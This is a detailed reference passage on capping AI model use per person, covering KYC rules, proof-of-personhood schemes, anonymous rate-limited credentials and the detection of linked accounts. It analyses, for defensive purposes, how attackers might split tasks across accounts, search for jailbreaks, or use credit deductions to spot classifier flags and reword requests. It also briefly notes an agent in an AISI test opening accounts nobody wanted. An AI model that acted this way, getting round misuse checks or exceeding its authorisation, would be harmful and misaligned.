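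The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including those on free trials. Companies would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, phone number and network addresses, and the name of anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it. They would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. Customers would have been exempt once the company established that they and their owners were American. The rule's main purpose was to help investigators trace hackers. It would still have allowed a verified customer to open many accounts.

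Critics doubted that the rule would stop the most capable attackers. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that had used valid accounts to remain undetected for a long time. ITIF also argued that the paperwork would divert cloud companies' security staff from finding attacks. The first objection is strong if the rule is meant to stop espionage, but weaker if it is meant to reveal who is training very large models, because that training requires far more computing power than hacking does.

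The proposal was still not law in March 2025, and by then President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. The government has since moved many KYC duties into its controls on chip exports. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the government imposes these duties country by country or case by case. For example, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows certain chip exports to China only if the buyer runs rigorous KYC checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

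In November 2026 the government went further. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, issued a rule that it said would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip restrictions (BIS, 2026). Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is roughly equal to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. To stay within the rule, a data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its customers.

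The threshold covers a single data centre or a group of linked ones. A Chinese company might therefore try to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators, none of which would know about the other rentals. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Reports from several companies could help the department notice a customer who had split its work among them, if each company found something suspicious enough to report.

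## Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood aims to give each person only one credential without collecting their name, as an identity check would. Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues (2017) proposed it under that name in *Proof-of-Personhood* as an alternative to proof of work and staked deposits, so that influence in a cryptocurrency would depend on the number of people rather than their wealth.

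### One body in one place

Pseudonym parties, which Bryan Ford and a co-author first proposed in 2008, rely on the fact that a person who uses two names still can't be in two rooms at once. People meet in person, and each leaves with one anonymous digital token that lasts until the next party, perhaps a month later.

*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (Ford, 2020) explains how a pseudonym party could work with a few hundred people. Everyone enters an enclosed space before a deadline, and the organisers then close the entrances. They scan one code from each person who leaves, and nobody may come back in. Afterwards they publish the list of codes. Anyone who attended or watched a video can compare the length of the list with the size of the crowd, so the organisers can't easily add people who don't exist. Parties in different cities have to take place at the same time, or one person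 could attend several. Encointer, a project from 2018, applies the same principle to many small meetings.

To get the 1,111 simultaneous accounts in the bulk extraction example, an attacker would need 1,111 people to attend the parties. But every honest user would have to attend too. Ford designed the parties mainly for online voting, where someone who misses a party loses a single vote until the next one. Losing access to an AI model for a month would be much worse for someone who uses it at work.

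### The same test at the same moment

Idena, a cryptocurrency network launched in August 2019, replaced the physical gathering with an online test. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes how it worked. Every one to three weeks, all users took the test at the same time, with two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of pictures in two different orders, only one of which told a story. A user had to pass four tests in a row to reach full status.

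Testing everyone at the same time meets one of the conditions in Douceur's lemmas, because nobody can finish the test for one account and then take it for another. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate from anecdotes that a few unusually quick people could pass the test for two accounts, and very few for three. They also report that programs failed to create fake accounts between the launch and May 2022. AI models have since become far better at interpreting pictures, so the puzzles alone would probably no longer keep programs out.

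A single worldwide test time is also inconvenient. Since 2023 Idena has held its sessions at 15:00 UTC, which is midnight in Tokyo.

### Vouching and video registers

In other schemes, existing members judge newcomers. In Proof of Humanity, an applicant submits a deposit and a video of themselves, and at least one member has to vouch for them. Any member can challenge the application over the next few days. If an online court called Kleros finds a violation, the challenger can take the deposit. Otherwise the applicant gets it back and joins. The register had about 17,000 members in 2022.

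BrightID has put newcomers on a video call with verifiers who ask them to do simple tasks. Reclaim Protocol's *We are thinking about Proof of Personhood wrong* argues that AI tools can now fake such a call convincingly. Reclaim Protocol sells a competing product, but the deepfakes that banks have reported make its claim plausible.

Ford has a more basic objection, which would apply even if every video were real. People can vouch for what they have seen, but they can't vouch that someone has no second account, because she could easily have one without their knowing. A woman could ask her colleagues to vouch for one account and her tennis club to vouch for another. Everyone would be telling the truth, and the system would have no way to distinguish her from two people.

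Ford finds a similar gap in government documents, because a genuine record of someone's life doesn't rule out a second record under another name. He also thinks it wrong to ask friends to vouch that someone has no other identity. People often have good reasons to keep parts of their lives separate, and such a rule would encourage their friends to spy on them.

A video register adds a check beyond vouching, since any member can compare a new face with older ones, and the deposit gives them a reason to do so. This check could catch the woman with two circles of friends, but it requires members to show their faces to strangers and fails if her second face is AI-generated.

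Another reply is that a scheme doesn't need to be perfect. Ohlhaver and colleagues quote Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who argues that a second identity should be much harder to get than a first, but that making it impossible could be harmful. If a determined person can get three accounts, that person can use three times the cap, and a provider could allow for this when setting it.

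Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, defend members' judgments on different grounds. They argue that systems that rely on a trusted authority leave open who verifies that authority. This is a reason to want an alternative to passports and KYC companies, but it doesn't answer Ford. Under a rule that requires only one voucher, someone who wanted twelve accounts would need just twelve acquaintances who didn't talk to one another about the vouching.

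### Comparing irises

World ID, from the project formerly called Worldcoin, looks for duplicate users by comparing people's irises. The user visits a device called an Orb, which scans their irises and converts the pattern into a code. If the code doesn't match anyone already on the register, the user gets a credential on their phone. The project keeps the code but not the scan, unless the user chooses otherwise. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that led World ID's development.

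False matches become more common as the register grows, as with the face searches described earlier. If the software wrongly matches two strangers with probability f and the register holds N people, a newcomer will have Nf false matches on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is very close to 1 − e^(−Nf) when f is small.

Ford puts the error rate of a good single biometric, such as one iris or one fingerprint, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Even at the lower rate, a newcomer's iris would falsely match about 10,000 of the more than one billion people registered in Aadhaar, India's identity system. Aadhaar therefore records two irises and ten fingerprints, and flags a newcomer only if enough of these match the same person. If the errors for the two irises were independent, requiring both to match would reduce that lower rate to 1 in 10 billion.

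The table shows what share of honest newcomers would match somebody else at each of three error rates. World had about 18 million people on its register in April 2026 and originally aimed for a billion.

| People on the register | One error in a billion | One in ten billion | One in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 18 million | 1.8% | 0.18% | 0.0018% |
| 1 billion | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |

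The total number of false matches grows faster still, roughly with the square of the register's size. Building a register of N people takes about N²/2 comparisons, or 162 trillion for 18 million people. An error rate of one in a billion comparisons would produce about 162,000 false matches. Somebody has to review these cases or turn the people away.

The operator can reduce false matches by requiring a closer resemblance before it flags anyone, but it then misses more real duplicates. Ford points out that this also helps a cheat, because their second registration may share only one or two features with the first.

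Like a face search, an iris search requires a database of everyone's biometrics. Storing codes instead of pictures limits what a thief could learn, but a code that can recognise a returning person is still sensitive.

### World ID's record

World has grown quickly but remains far below its target. It announced six million sign-ups in July 2024. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Business Insider, says that Orbs had verified nearly 18 million people by April 2026, less than 2% of the billion World originally wanted. The report suggests that people may be reluctant to hand over biometric data, and notes that they also have to travel to an Orb. In October 2026 World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries, but according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App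 for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, users still need an Orb to get the app's proof that they are human.

Several governments have restricted the project's data collection, and some later lifted the restrictions. Spain's data protection authority ordered a temporary stop in March 2024. In January 2025, Brazil's authority barred the project from paying people there for iris scans. Payment may help a register grow, but it makes it harder to tell whether people freely agreed to give up their data.

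The Orb is a possible weak point. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, the project's own white paper says that determined attackers may fool or compromise some Orbs. A compromised Orb could in principle register people who don't exist, which would be worse than one person registering twice.

### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out what any personhood credential should do, whoever issues it. Its 32 authors, some of them from OpenAI and Microsoft, disagree about whether iris scans, identity documents or vouching is best, and the paper doesn't choose between them.

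The first requirement is a credential limit. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and either makes credentials expire or regularly checks that the original holders still have them. For example, a government could offer one to everyone with a tax number. The check should include something that happened offline, such as the appointment at which the holder got a passport, because AI systems can't appear in person.

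Their second requirement is unlinkable pseudonymity. A user has a different pseudonym at each service, and the services can't connect those pseudonyms even if they cooperate with the issuer. Cryptography makes this possible by letting users prove they hold a valid credential without showing which one. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, have since begun to develop a formal theory of such systems.

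A provider could use the pseudonym to enforce a ban without learning the user's name, because a credential can't produce a new pseudonym at the same service. But other providers wouldn't learn of the ban, so someone banned by Anthropic could use the same credential at OpenAI. A user could also divide a project between the two from the start.

Adler and colleagues also favour having several issuers, so that no single one can decide who counts as a person online. Each person could then get a small number of credentials. If a provider accepted credentials from six issuers, one person could open six accounts, and an attacker dividing a task among twelve accounts would need two people instead of twelve. The limit would still matter for large jobs, since the 6,111 accounts in the bulk extraction example would take about 1,020 people.

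Frequent proof-of-personhood checks could frustrate older users, and people without a credential could lose access to important services. A hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. People may stop speaking freely if they don't believe a system protects their anonymity, even when it does. A service could trick users into uploading identity documents by pretending that their credentials need renewing.

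They also warn that an issuer could create false credentials for its own benefit, or become less trustworthy as its staff change. World has since lost several senior people, including its heads of information security and of legal and privacy matters, according to InternetUA. Users and services have to trust an issuer for years, though these departures don't show that anything is wrong with World's credentials.

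If holders can easily cancel a lost or stolen credential and get another, the old one soon becomes worthless to a thief. But someone could also use the replacement process to collect several credentials, so the issuer has to make it easy enough for victims to use and strict enough to preserve the limit on credentials per person.

### Hiring a person

Iris scans make it hard to convince a system that a nonexistent person exists or that one person is two different people. Like know-your-customer (KYC) checks, they don't stop an attacker from hiring a real person.

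Idena provides unusually good evidence of hiring because anyone can inspect its transactions. Accounts earned a median of $14 per session for passing the tests and helping to run the network. By late 2020 some accounts were sending their earnings to the same address at the same moment. One operator in Russia told the Idena team that more than 500 people were willing to take the tests for pay. An operator in Indonesia later turned out to have over 1,400 paid accounts, more than the 1,111 that the bulk extraction job needs at one time.

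Ohlhaver and colleagues studied the 31 largest pools on Idena, meaning groups of accounts under one operator. All showed signs that the operator held the members' secret keys, which give full control of an account. The researchers treated pools that exchanged money with each other as having the same operator, which left 23 operators. In May 2022 these operators controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts.

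The researchers call most of the members "puppets", people who didn't understand what they had given away. This is partly an inference from the fact that they found no advertising for legitimate account management and no complaints from members, which would be surprising if so many people had knowingly hired someone to manage their accounts. Two of the three authors hold Idena's currency, and one of them is a founder, though the findings are not favorable to the project. For an AI provider, whether the members understood the deal matters less, because one operator controls the accounts either way.

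Idena made buying accounts risky because a fifth of each account's earnings stayed locked inside it, and a seller could destroy the account after the sale by withdrawing that money. Operators instead paid people to keep taking the tests. They could afford to because a session took less than an hour and the median wage was about $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia.

The bulk extraction job uses 100,000 account-days. Renting accounts for $2 a fortnight, about the lowest reward that Idena's accounts earned, would cost the attacker at least $14,000. At $14 a fortnight, the rent would be $100,000, as much as the attacker pays for the model's answers. But if bans apply to people rather than accounts, the attacker must recruit 6,111 people, roughly as many as all 23 operators controlled together.

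People have also sold World IDs. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite reports from 2023 that sellers on Chinese websites offered verified accounts from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, allegedly for $30 each. At that price, twelve accounts would cost $360 and 6,111 would cost about $183,000, well below the roughly $900,000 at which the job stops being profitable. The price is nearly four times the $8 that some people charged to pass a KYC check, but neither figure is recent.

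Hiring someone to pass the check leaves less evidence under proof of personhood than under KYC. After a KYC check, investigators know the hired person's name and can ask who paid them. If a proof-of-personhood check recorded no name, investigators may have no one to ask.

Regular checks can turn the sale of a credential into a rental, because the buyer needs the original person for each check. World's white paper suggested having the user's phone compare their face with the registered person's, though it acknowledged that the phone might not be trustworthy. Idena tested its users every few weeks and still ended up with large pools. Adler and colleagues expect similar "authentication farms" wherever people can use a credential without limit to verify accounts for others.

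Ford suggests giving people at a pseudonym party a moment of enforced privacy, which could protect them from vote buyers. This works better for votes than for AI access, because a vote buyer may be unable to check that the seller kept the bargain, while someone who buys an AI account can immediately see whether it works.

Idena had more success when it stopped trying to prevent pools and made them visible. From March 2021 it let people join pools openly but gave each pool only one vote. Pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network in June 2021 to 61% in May 2022, when they held only 2.4% of the votes. An AI provider could similarly give each pool one person's allowance, but only if it could recognise the pool.

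### A cap per human

No AI provider is known to use a personhood credential to set its usage limits. World announced integrations with Tinder, Zoom and DocuSign in April 2026. It has since offered its tools to banks, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026).

A per-person cap would suit consumer chat accounts best, because companies often need far more requests than their staff could make by hand. Suppose a provider allows each person 100 requests a day. A firm with 40 employees could send 4,000, which might be enough for the employees' own questions. If its customer service software needs 50,000 a day, the firm would need another 460 people.

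The provider could exempt companies after checking them, but an attacker would then have more reason to set up a company than to hire a crowd. The provider could instead ask each of a company's customers for a credential and count their requests separately, but customers without a credential couldn't use the company's software. This rule also wouldn't necessarily stop a relay, a service that forwards many customers' requests, because the relay's customers may be real people with their own credentials.

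Software agents raise a similar problem, since they can't pass an iris scan or attend an event in person. Adler and colleagues propose that an agent carry proof that a real person has delegated a task to it. A service could then recognise that fifty agents act for the same person without learning who that person is. All fifty would share one person's allowance, so creating more agents wouldn't increase it.

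A daily cap of 100 requests, designed for a person typing questions, is too small for an agent, which would use it up in about 17 minutes at one request every ten seconds. If the provider raises the cap to 10,000 to accommodate agents, the bulk extraction job needs only about 61 people instead of 6,111. Letting honest users do more with each credential also makes it more valuable to an attacker who rents it.

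Systems for connecting agents to people are still at an early stage. World has outlined possible checks for agents, according to EconoTimes. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Web 4.0* that only two of 13 technical standards for AI agents on the Ethereum network were final. A credential requirement might have prevented the agent in AISI's test from opening accounts that nobody at AISI wanted, as long as the agent couldn't use a person's credential without asking.

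## Anonymous credentials that enforce a limit

A provider that limits each person's use normally counts requests under an account or pseudonym, which creates a record of everything that person has asked. Anonymous credentials let the provider enforce the same limit without such a record. If the limit is three requests a day, for example, the provider can refuse a fourth without knowing who sent it or which three requests that person sent earlier.

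This requires unlinkability, meaning that nobody can tell that two uses of a credential came from the same holder. The personhood credentials of Adler and colleagues provide it only between services, not within one.

### A cap of three requests a day

One way to do this is the Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), which *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies in full. ARC uses elliptic curves, which are sets of points that a computer can add together. A computer can quickly multiply a point by a large number, but an ordinary computer can't feasibly work out that number from the result.

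To get a credential, the user's software picks a large random secret m and a second random number r, then sends the provider the point C = mG + rH, where G and H are public points. Every possible secret fits C with some value of r, so C reveals nothing about m. If the provider approves the user, it signs C. The software then removes the part of the signature that depends on r, which leaves a valid signature on a secret the provider has never seen.

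With each request, the user must show that they hold such a signature. Sending the signature itself would make them recognisable, so their software scrambles it with a new random number and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the provider verify that a statement is true without learning anything else.

In a simple proof of this kind, a user shows that they know the number m for which P = mG. They pick a random number b and send bG. A hash function turns this message into an unpredictable number c, and the user answers with s = b − cm. The provider checks that sG + cP equals bG. If m is 20, b is 50 and c is 3, then s is −10, and s + cm is −10 + 3 × 20 = 50, which equals b. Someone who didn't know m couldn't reliably find an s that passes this check, and because b is random, s reveals nothing about m. ARC combines several such proofs.

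The software also computes a nullifier, a one-time tag that makes reuse detectable without identifying the holder. In ARC the tag is T/(m + i), where T is a public point that changes each period, m is the signed secret and i is a counter. With a cap of three, i can be 0, 1 or 2. The user proves in zero knowledge that the tag was computed from the signed secret and a counter below the cap, without revealing either.

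A toy version replaces the points with whole numbers that wrap round after 100, as the hours on a clock wrap round after 12. Suppose the secret is 20 and Monday's T is 7. The tag for counter 0 is the number that gives 7 when multiplied by 20. That is 66, because 20 × 66 = 1,320, which is 7 more than 13 × 101. Counters 1 and 2 are added to the secret, so the multiplier becomes 21 and then 22, and the tags are 34 and 60. On Tuesday T changes to 12, and the same user's three tags become 41, 15 and 74.

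If the user sets the counter to 3 for a fourth request on Monday, they can't prove that it is below the cap. If they reuse an earlier counter value, they get the same tag as before, which the provider finds on its list and rejects. A made-up secret fails because the provider never signed it.

The provider's list also contains everyone else's tags, and nothing on it shows that 66, 34 and 60 belong together. With numbers this small, the provider could try every possible secret, but a real curve has far too many to try.

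### Tokens, tags and credits

Privacy Pass, an existing internet standard, enforces a limit more simply. The provider signs a batch of disguised random numbers, and the user spends one of these tokens per request. Each number is its own nullifier, so the provider can cap a user at three requests a day by issuing three tokens a day. *Whether to advance the Extensions and Public Metadata drafts* (2026) is a mailing-list discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. In it, a Google engineer says the company uses this extension work in production.

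*Anonymous credentials* (2025), by the web security company Cloudflare, describes drawbacks of the common type of token. Issuing a thousand of them takes about 500 kilobytes of data, and the provider can't cancel them afterwards.

K-times anonymous authentication schemes let a user show one credential anonymously up to k times, and ARC is a recent example. In some older schemes, anyone who exceeds the limit reveals their identity. An ARC user who repeats a counter reveals only that the same person sent both requests.

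Rate-limiting nullifiers punish overuse more harshly. Each request reveals one point on a straight line, y = k + ax, where k is the user's secret, x comes from the message and the slope a is different for each numbered ticket. A single point is consistent with any secret, but a second point on the same line reveals k. For example, if k is 20 and a is 7, a message with x = 3 gives y = 41. Spending the same ticket on a second message with x = 5 gives y = 55. Anyone can then calculate that the slope is (55 − 41)/(5 − 3) = 7 and the secret is 41 − 7 × 3 = 20, and use the secret to claim the user's deposit.

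*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) specifies a system, ACT, that works more like a prepaid card. In its example, Alice buys a token worth 1,000 credits from a provider. To make a request that costs 50, she reveals the token's nullifier and proves in zero knowledge that the token holds at least 50 credits. The provider then signs a new token worth 950 without seeing her balance or the new nullifier. Alice needs the new token before she can spend again, so she can send only one request at a time, whereas an ARC user can send several at once.

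Cloudflare measured the resources needed to run these systems. The table includes two types of Privacy Pass token: the common type, which is based on RSA signatures, and VOPRF, a faster type that only the issuer can check.

| | Server time to issue 1,000 uses | Server time to check one use | Data the user sends per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass (RSA) | 2,690 ms | 0.04 ms | 300 bytes |
| Privacy Pass (VOPRF) | 99 ms | 0.06 ms | 96 bytes |
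| ARC | 1.3 ms | 0.74 ms | 288 bytes |
| ACT | 0.25 ms | 1.8 ms | 1,867 bytes |

For a thousand uses, the server spends a total of about 0.16 seconds on VOPRF tokens, 0.74 on ARC, 1.8 on ACT and 2.7 on RSA tokens. Cloudflare timed ARC before ARC's designers added the proof that the counter is below the cap. With a cap of 1,000, that proof increases the data per use to about 1,600 bytes, according to the formula in the 2026 specification.

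An AI provider could easily handle this computation and storage. At ACT's speed, checking the ten million exchanges in the bulk extraction example would take about five hours of server time. ACT needs 32 bytes for each nullifier, so a provider with a billion requests a day would store another 32 gigabytes a day, and it could delete nullifiers once their tokens had expired.

### Why work on ARC stopped

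An IETF working group adopted ARC in October 2025 on condition that a panel of cryptographers approve it, according to IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2025). The group dropped it nine months later because it couldn't find an attractive version whose unlinkability would survive quantum computers, according to the document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026).

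Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, explains the attack, in which a quantum computer could undo the division that hides the secret in a tag. From Monday's tags of 66, 34 and 60, it would recover 20, 21 and 22. Real secrets come from such an enormous range that three consecutive numbers almost certainly belong to one person. A provider could therefore store its tags now and link them years later.

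ACT and Privacy Pass tokens don't have this weakness. Before an ACT user reveals a nullifier, the provider sees it only inside a point like C, which is equally consistent with every possible nullifier. An attacker with a quantum computer could forge ACT credentials, but this would defeat the cap without compromising past users' privacy. Patton expects attackers with early quantum computers to have more valuable targets. He also describes a repair for ARC, but its computation would grow in proportion to the cap, so it suits a cap of three much better than one of 10,000.

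### Paying for AI models

*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) lists private access to AI models among the uses of ACT. Cloudflare and Google have explored using ACT to limit requests from AI agents, according to Schlesinger's slides, *Anonymous Credit Tokens*.

*ZK API Usage Credits* (Crapis and Buterin, February 2026) is the most detailed proposal for AI payments. A user deposits money in a contract on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and then pays for requests anonymously with tickets. Rate-limiting nullifiers stop anyone from spending the same ticket twice.

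The price of an answer depends on its length, which nobody knows in advance. The user therefore sets aside a maximum price for each request, and the provider refunds whatever the answer doesn't use. Suppose the deposit is $100, the maximum is $1 and each answer costs 20 cents. The user can send 100 requests before any refund arrives, and nearly 500 in total as the refunds come in.

Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit to deter misuse, such as attempts to get instructions for building a weapon. If a user breaks the provider's rules, the provider can destroy this deposit but not keep it, so it gains nothing from false accusations. Each case goes on the public record with the nullifier of the offending request. But a nullifier can't be traced to a user, so the scheme would need another way to identify which deposit to destroy.

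Readers of the proposal raised other problems. A former machine learning engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argued that a provider could use the length and timing of answers to work out which requests came from the same user. The engineer suggested selling answers in a few fixed sizes, which would hide their length but cost users an estimated 20–40% more. Another reader noted that people may identify themselves through what they write. A further reply to *ZK API Usage Credits* points out that the deposit is public, so an observer could learn that someone uses a private AI service before they send any requests. One team has built a demonstration without the rate limiting or the penalty for double spending.

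### What the provider can no longer see

An unlinkable credential enforces the cap but takes away the history that providers use to catch misuse. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft that applies ARC to automated website visitors, supports limits on each visitor but explicitly does not support blocklists or audits of a visitor's behaviour, because these depend on knowing which visitor is responsible.

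The provider can still run a classifier on each request and refuse any flagged as dangerous. It can also read a whole conversation if the user sends the earlier messages along with each new one. But it can't add up a user's flags across separate conversations or ban that user.

Unlinkable credentials make most of the attacks in the earlier cost table cheaper, because the provider has no history for any user. An attacker who would have divided a task among twelve accounts needs only one credential, so at $2 each the cost falls from $24 to $2. The search for a jailbreak takes one credential instead of 100 accounts, because the provider can't ban a user for repeated failures, and a single user can make all 1,000 attempts in ten days.

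Bulk extraction remains harder because the cap still applies. But if the provider can't ban anyone, the attacker never has to replace an account and needs only 1,111 accounts instead of 6,111.

Honest users get privacy in return, though less than one might expect from the mathematics. Schlesinger and Katz warn that network addresses, timing and the amounts people spend can still link requests. A provider that regrouped anonymous requests by their wording to catch attackers would also take away honest users' privacy.

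### Pseudonyms with a time limit

A provider could instead give each user a pseudonym for a fixed period. The provider would see everything the user did in that period but couldn't connect it with what they did in the next.

The example from the start of this reference shows how much the length of the period matters. One person needs 2,000 requests, the cap is 40 a day, and the classifier flags 2% of the requests. The provider checks a user more closely after five flags in a week and bans them after ten in total.

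| Pseudonym lasts | What the provider does | Time to finish the job |
|---|---|---|
| One day | Nothing, since each pseudonym gets about one flag | 50 days |
| One week | Starts closer checks on the last day of each week | 50 days, if the checks don't stop it |
| 30 days | Bans the user after 500 requests, until the next pseudonym | About 103 days |
| Permanently | Bans the user after 500 requests | Never |

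If each user has a permanent pseudonym at each provider, as in Adler and colleagues' design, the provider can keep a user's history and enforce a ban. But that history includes every question the user has asked there, and some of those questions may identify them. An attacker can still divide the work between providers.

Quantum computers could weaken such pseudonyms as well. According to Hyperledger's *2025-05-12 AnonCreds Working Group Meeting* (2025), services that shared their pseudonyms with each other could use a quantum computer to link the same person across those services.

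A provider could also turn ACT into a pseudonym system without telling anyone. Each token carries a label, such as the current month, which the user reveals when spending the token. If the provider gives every user a different label, it can follow each user from one token to the next. Schlesinger and Katz therefore require a shared label wherever users need full unlinkability, but users would need a way to check that their label is shared.

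### Blocking people without recognising them

A blocklistable credential lets a provider ban the person behind a request without learning who they are. The provider adds the request's tag to a public list, and every user must then prove in zero knowledge that none of the listed tags came from their own secret. The banned person can't do this, while everyone else reveals only that they are not on the list. In simple versions the proof takes longer as the list grows, which could be a serious problem for a provider that bans millions of accounts.

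ACT can block users with less overhead, since the provider can end a user's access by refusing to issue the next token. With either method, the provider usually has to decide whether to block someone on the evidence of one request. That may be enough if someone asks directly for help with a weapon, but not if they split the task into harmless-looking questions.

Cloudflare suggests getting around this by charging more credits for suspicious requests. The history then accumulates inside the user's token, where the provider can't read it. Suppose each user gets 1,200 credits a month, and the provider charges one credit for an ordinary request and 100 for a flagged one. For the person in the earlier example, every 50 requests would use 149 credits, so they would run out after about 400 requests instead of 1,200.

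An honest user would lose 99 requests to each false alarm. An attacker could tell from the number of credits deducted which requests the classifier had flagged, and could reword the next one. Questions that raise no suspicion individually would still use only one credit each.

Future credentials may enforce more complex rules. Schlesinger's *ACT Update* (2026) proposes credentials with a hidden access level, which would let trusted users spend more per request without the provider learning who has which level.

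### Letting a third party identify users

Another compromise is to include the user's encrypted identity in each request, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the identity is correct. Only an outside authority, such as a court, has the decryption key. If a request looks dangerous enough, the provider asks the authority to decrypt the user's identity.

Unlike a blocklist, this can lead investigators to a person. It could also restore part of the history, because the authority could report, without naming the user, that 40 flagged requests came from one person. But a provider that received 100 million requests a day and flagged one in a thousand would have 100,000 for the authority to open every day, far too many for anyone to consider carefully.

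Users also have to trust the authority never to open requests improperly, and a thief who stole its key could identify the sender of every stored request. Dividing the key among several organisations would reduce this risk. Someone who splits a task into harmless questions would again give the provider no reason to ask the authority for their identity. If an attacker had hired someone to get the credential, the authority would find the hired person's name rather than the attacker's.

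### The first credential

The methods described so far limit what one credential can do. If a person has ten credentials, the cryptography hides that they belong to the same person. Schlesinger and Meunier's specification does not cover who should receive a credential. Cloudflare's demonstration gives an agent three credits to spend on viewing a pizza menu, and Cloudflare suggests asking for a login or a computing puzzle before issuing them. If the puzzle were the only check, anyone could get three more credits by solving it again.

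The issuing check matters more here than it does for ordinary accounts, because a provider can often detect a farm of ordinary accounts later from its behaviour and close it, but may be unable to do this with unlinkable credentials. At the prices in earlier sections, the 1,111 credentials for bulk extraction would cost about $290 if the provider asked only for an American phone number, about $8,900 if the attacker had to hire people with genuine identity documents at $8 each, or about $33,000 if the attacker bought World IDs at $30 each. Even the highest of these costs is small compared with the $1 million that the answers are worth in that example.

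Expiry dates help a little. If credentials last a month and everyone has to pass the check again to renew, a 90-day job takes about 3,300 checks instead of 1,111. The provider still can't deny renewal for past misuse, since it doesn't know who was responsible.

A provider could combine ACT with proof of personhood. In ACT, the same organisation must issue and accept the credits, so a government couldn't issue them directly for use at an AI company. But the company could ask for a personhood credential once a month and give each pseudonym one batch of credits. It would know which pseudonyms had collected their credits, but not what anyone did with them.

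People could still sell their credits. An ACT user can spend zero credits to exchange a token for a new one that nobody can link to the old one. Schlesinger and Katz recommend this as a safe way to hand a token to someone else. It would be just as convenient for an attacker collecting unused credits from thousands of real people.

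## Detecting accounts that act together

The checks described so far are meant to keep one person from getting many accounts. Some people will get them anyway, so a provider can also look for accounts that the same person or organization controls and treat them as one customer. This detection happens only after the accounts are in use, so an attacker nearly always benefits from them first.

### Shared cards, addresses and devices

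The easiest evidence to use is metadata, meaning information about an account other than what its user writes, such as its payment card, device and network address.

A shared detail is stronger evidence that two accounts have the same principal when unrelated accounts rarely share it. Suppose one pair of accounts in a million has the same principal, and these pairs have matching device fingerprints half the time, while unrelated pairs match one time in 10,000. A match is then 5,000 times as likely for accounts with the same principal, but a matching pair still has only a 0.5% chance of having the same principal because such pairs are so rare.

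A shared card is stronger evidence. If 20% of pairs with the same principal share a card, and only one in ten million pairs with different principals does, a match raises the chance that two accounts have the same principal to about 67%. If the card and the fingerprint both match, the odds of a single principal are 10,000 to 1. But this assumes that card and fingerprint matches are independent when the principals differ, and they aren't for a couple who share a tablet and a credit card.

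Links can also form chains. Ann may share a card with her husband, who shares an office network address with 300 colleagues. A provider that followed every link would put all 302 people in one group. It can avoid this by ignoring addresses that many accounts share or by requiring several details to match, but it then misses more real account farms.

A careful operator who pays for separate cards and home internet connections leaves few links of this kind. The accounts may still behave alike.

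### Accounts in lockstep

Facebook faced this problem when people began selling fake Likes for business pages. Each account can like a page only once, so a seller with many customers has to reuse accounts across pages. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that searches for groups of accounts that all liked the same set of pages, with the Likes for each page falling within a short period.

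In their example, the program reacts when 20 accounts like the same five pages and the Likes for each page fall within a week. A seller with 1,000 accounts can use all of them on the first four pages. From the fifth page on, only 19 of them can like a page in any one week, or fewer than three a day, because a twentieth would complete the pattern. Beutel and colleagues call this multi-user rate limiting, and Facebook can enforce it without knowing who runs the accounts.

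Facebook staff checked 22 of the groups that CopyCatch found in February 2013, and all 22 had produced Likes deceptively. But only five consisted of fake accounts, while thirteen involved malicious browser extensions, which had presumably made real people's accounts like pages without their knowledge. Facebook removed some of the accounts' recent Likes and stopped them from liking pages for a month. If an AI provider permanently banned the accounts in groups like these, it would lock many victims out of their own accounts.

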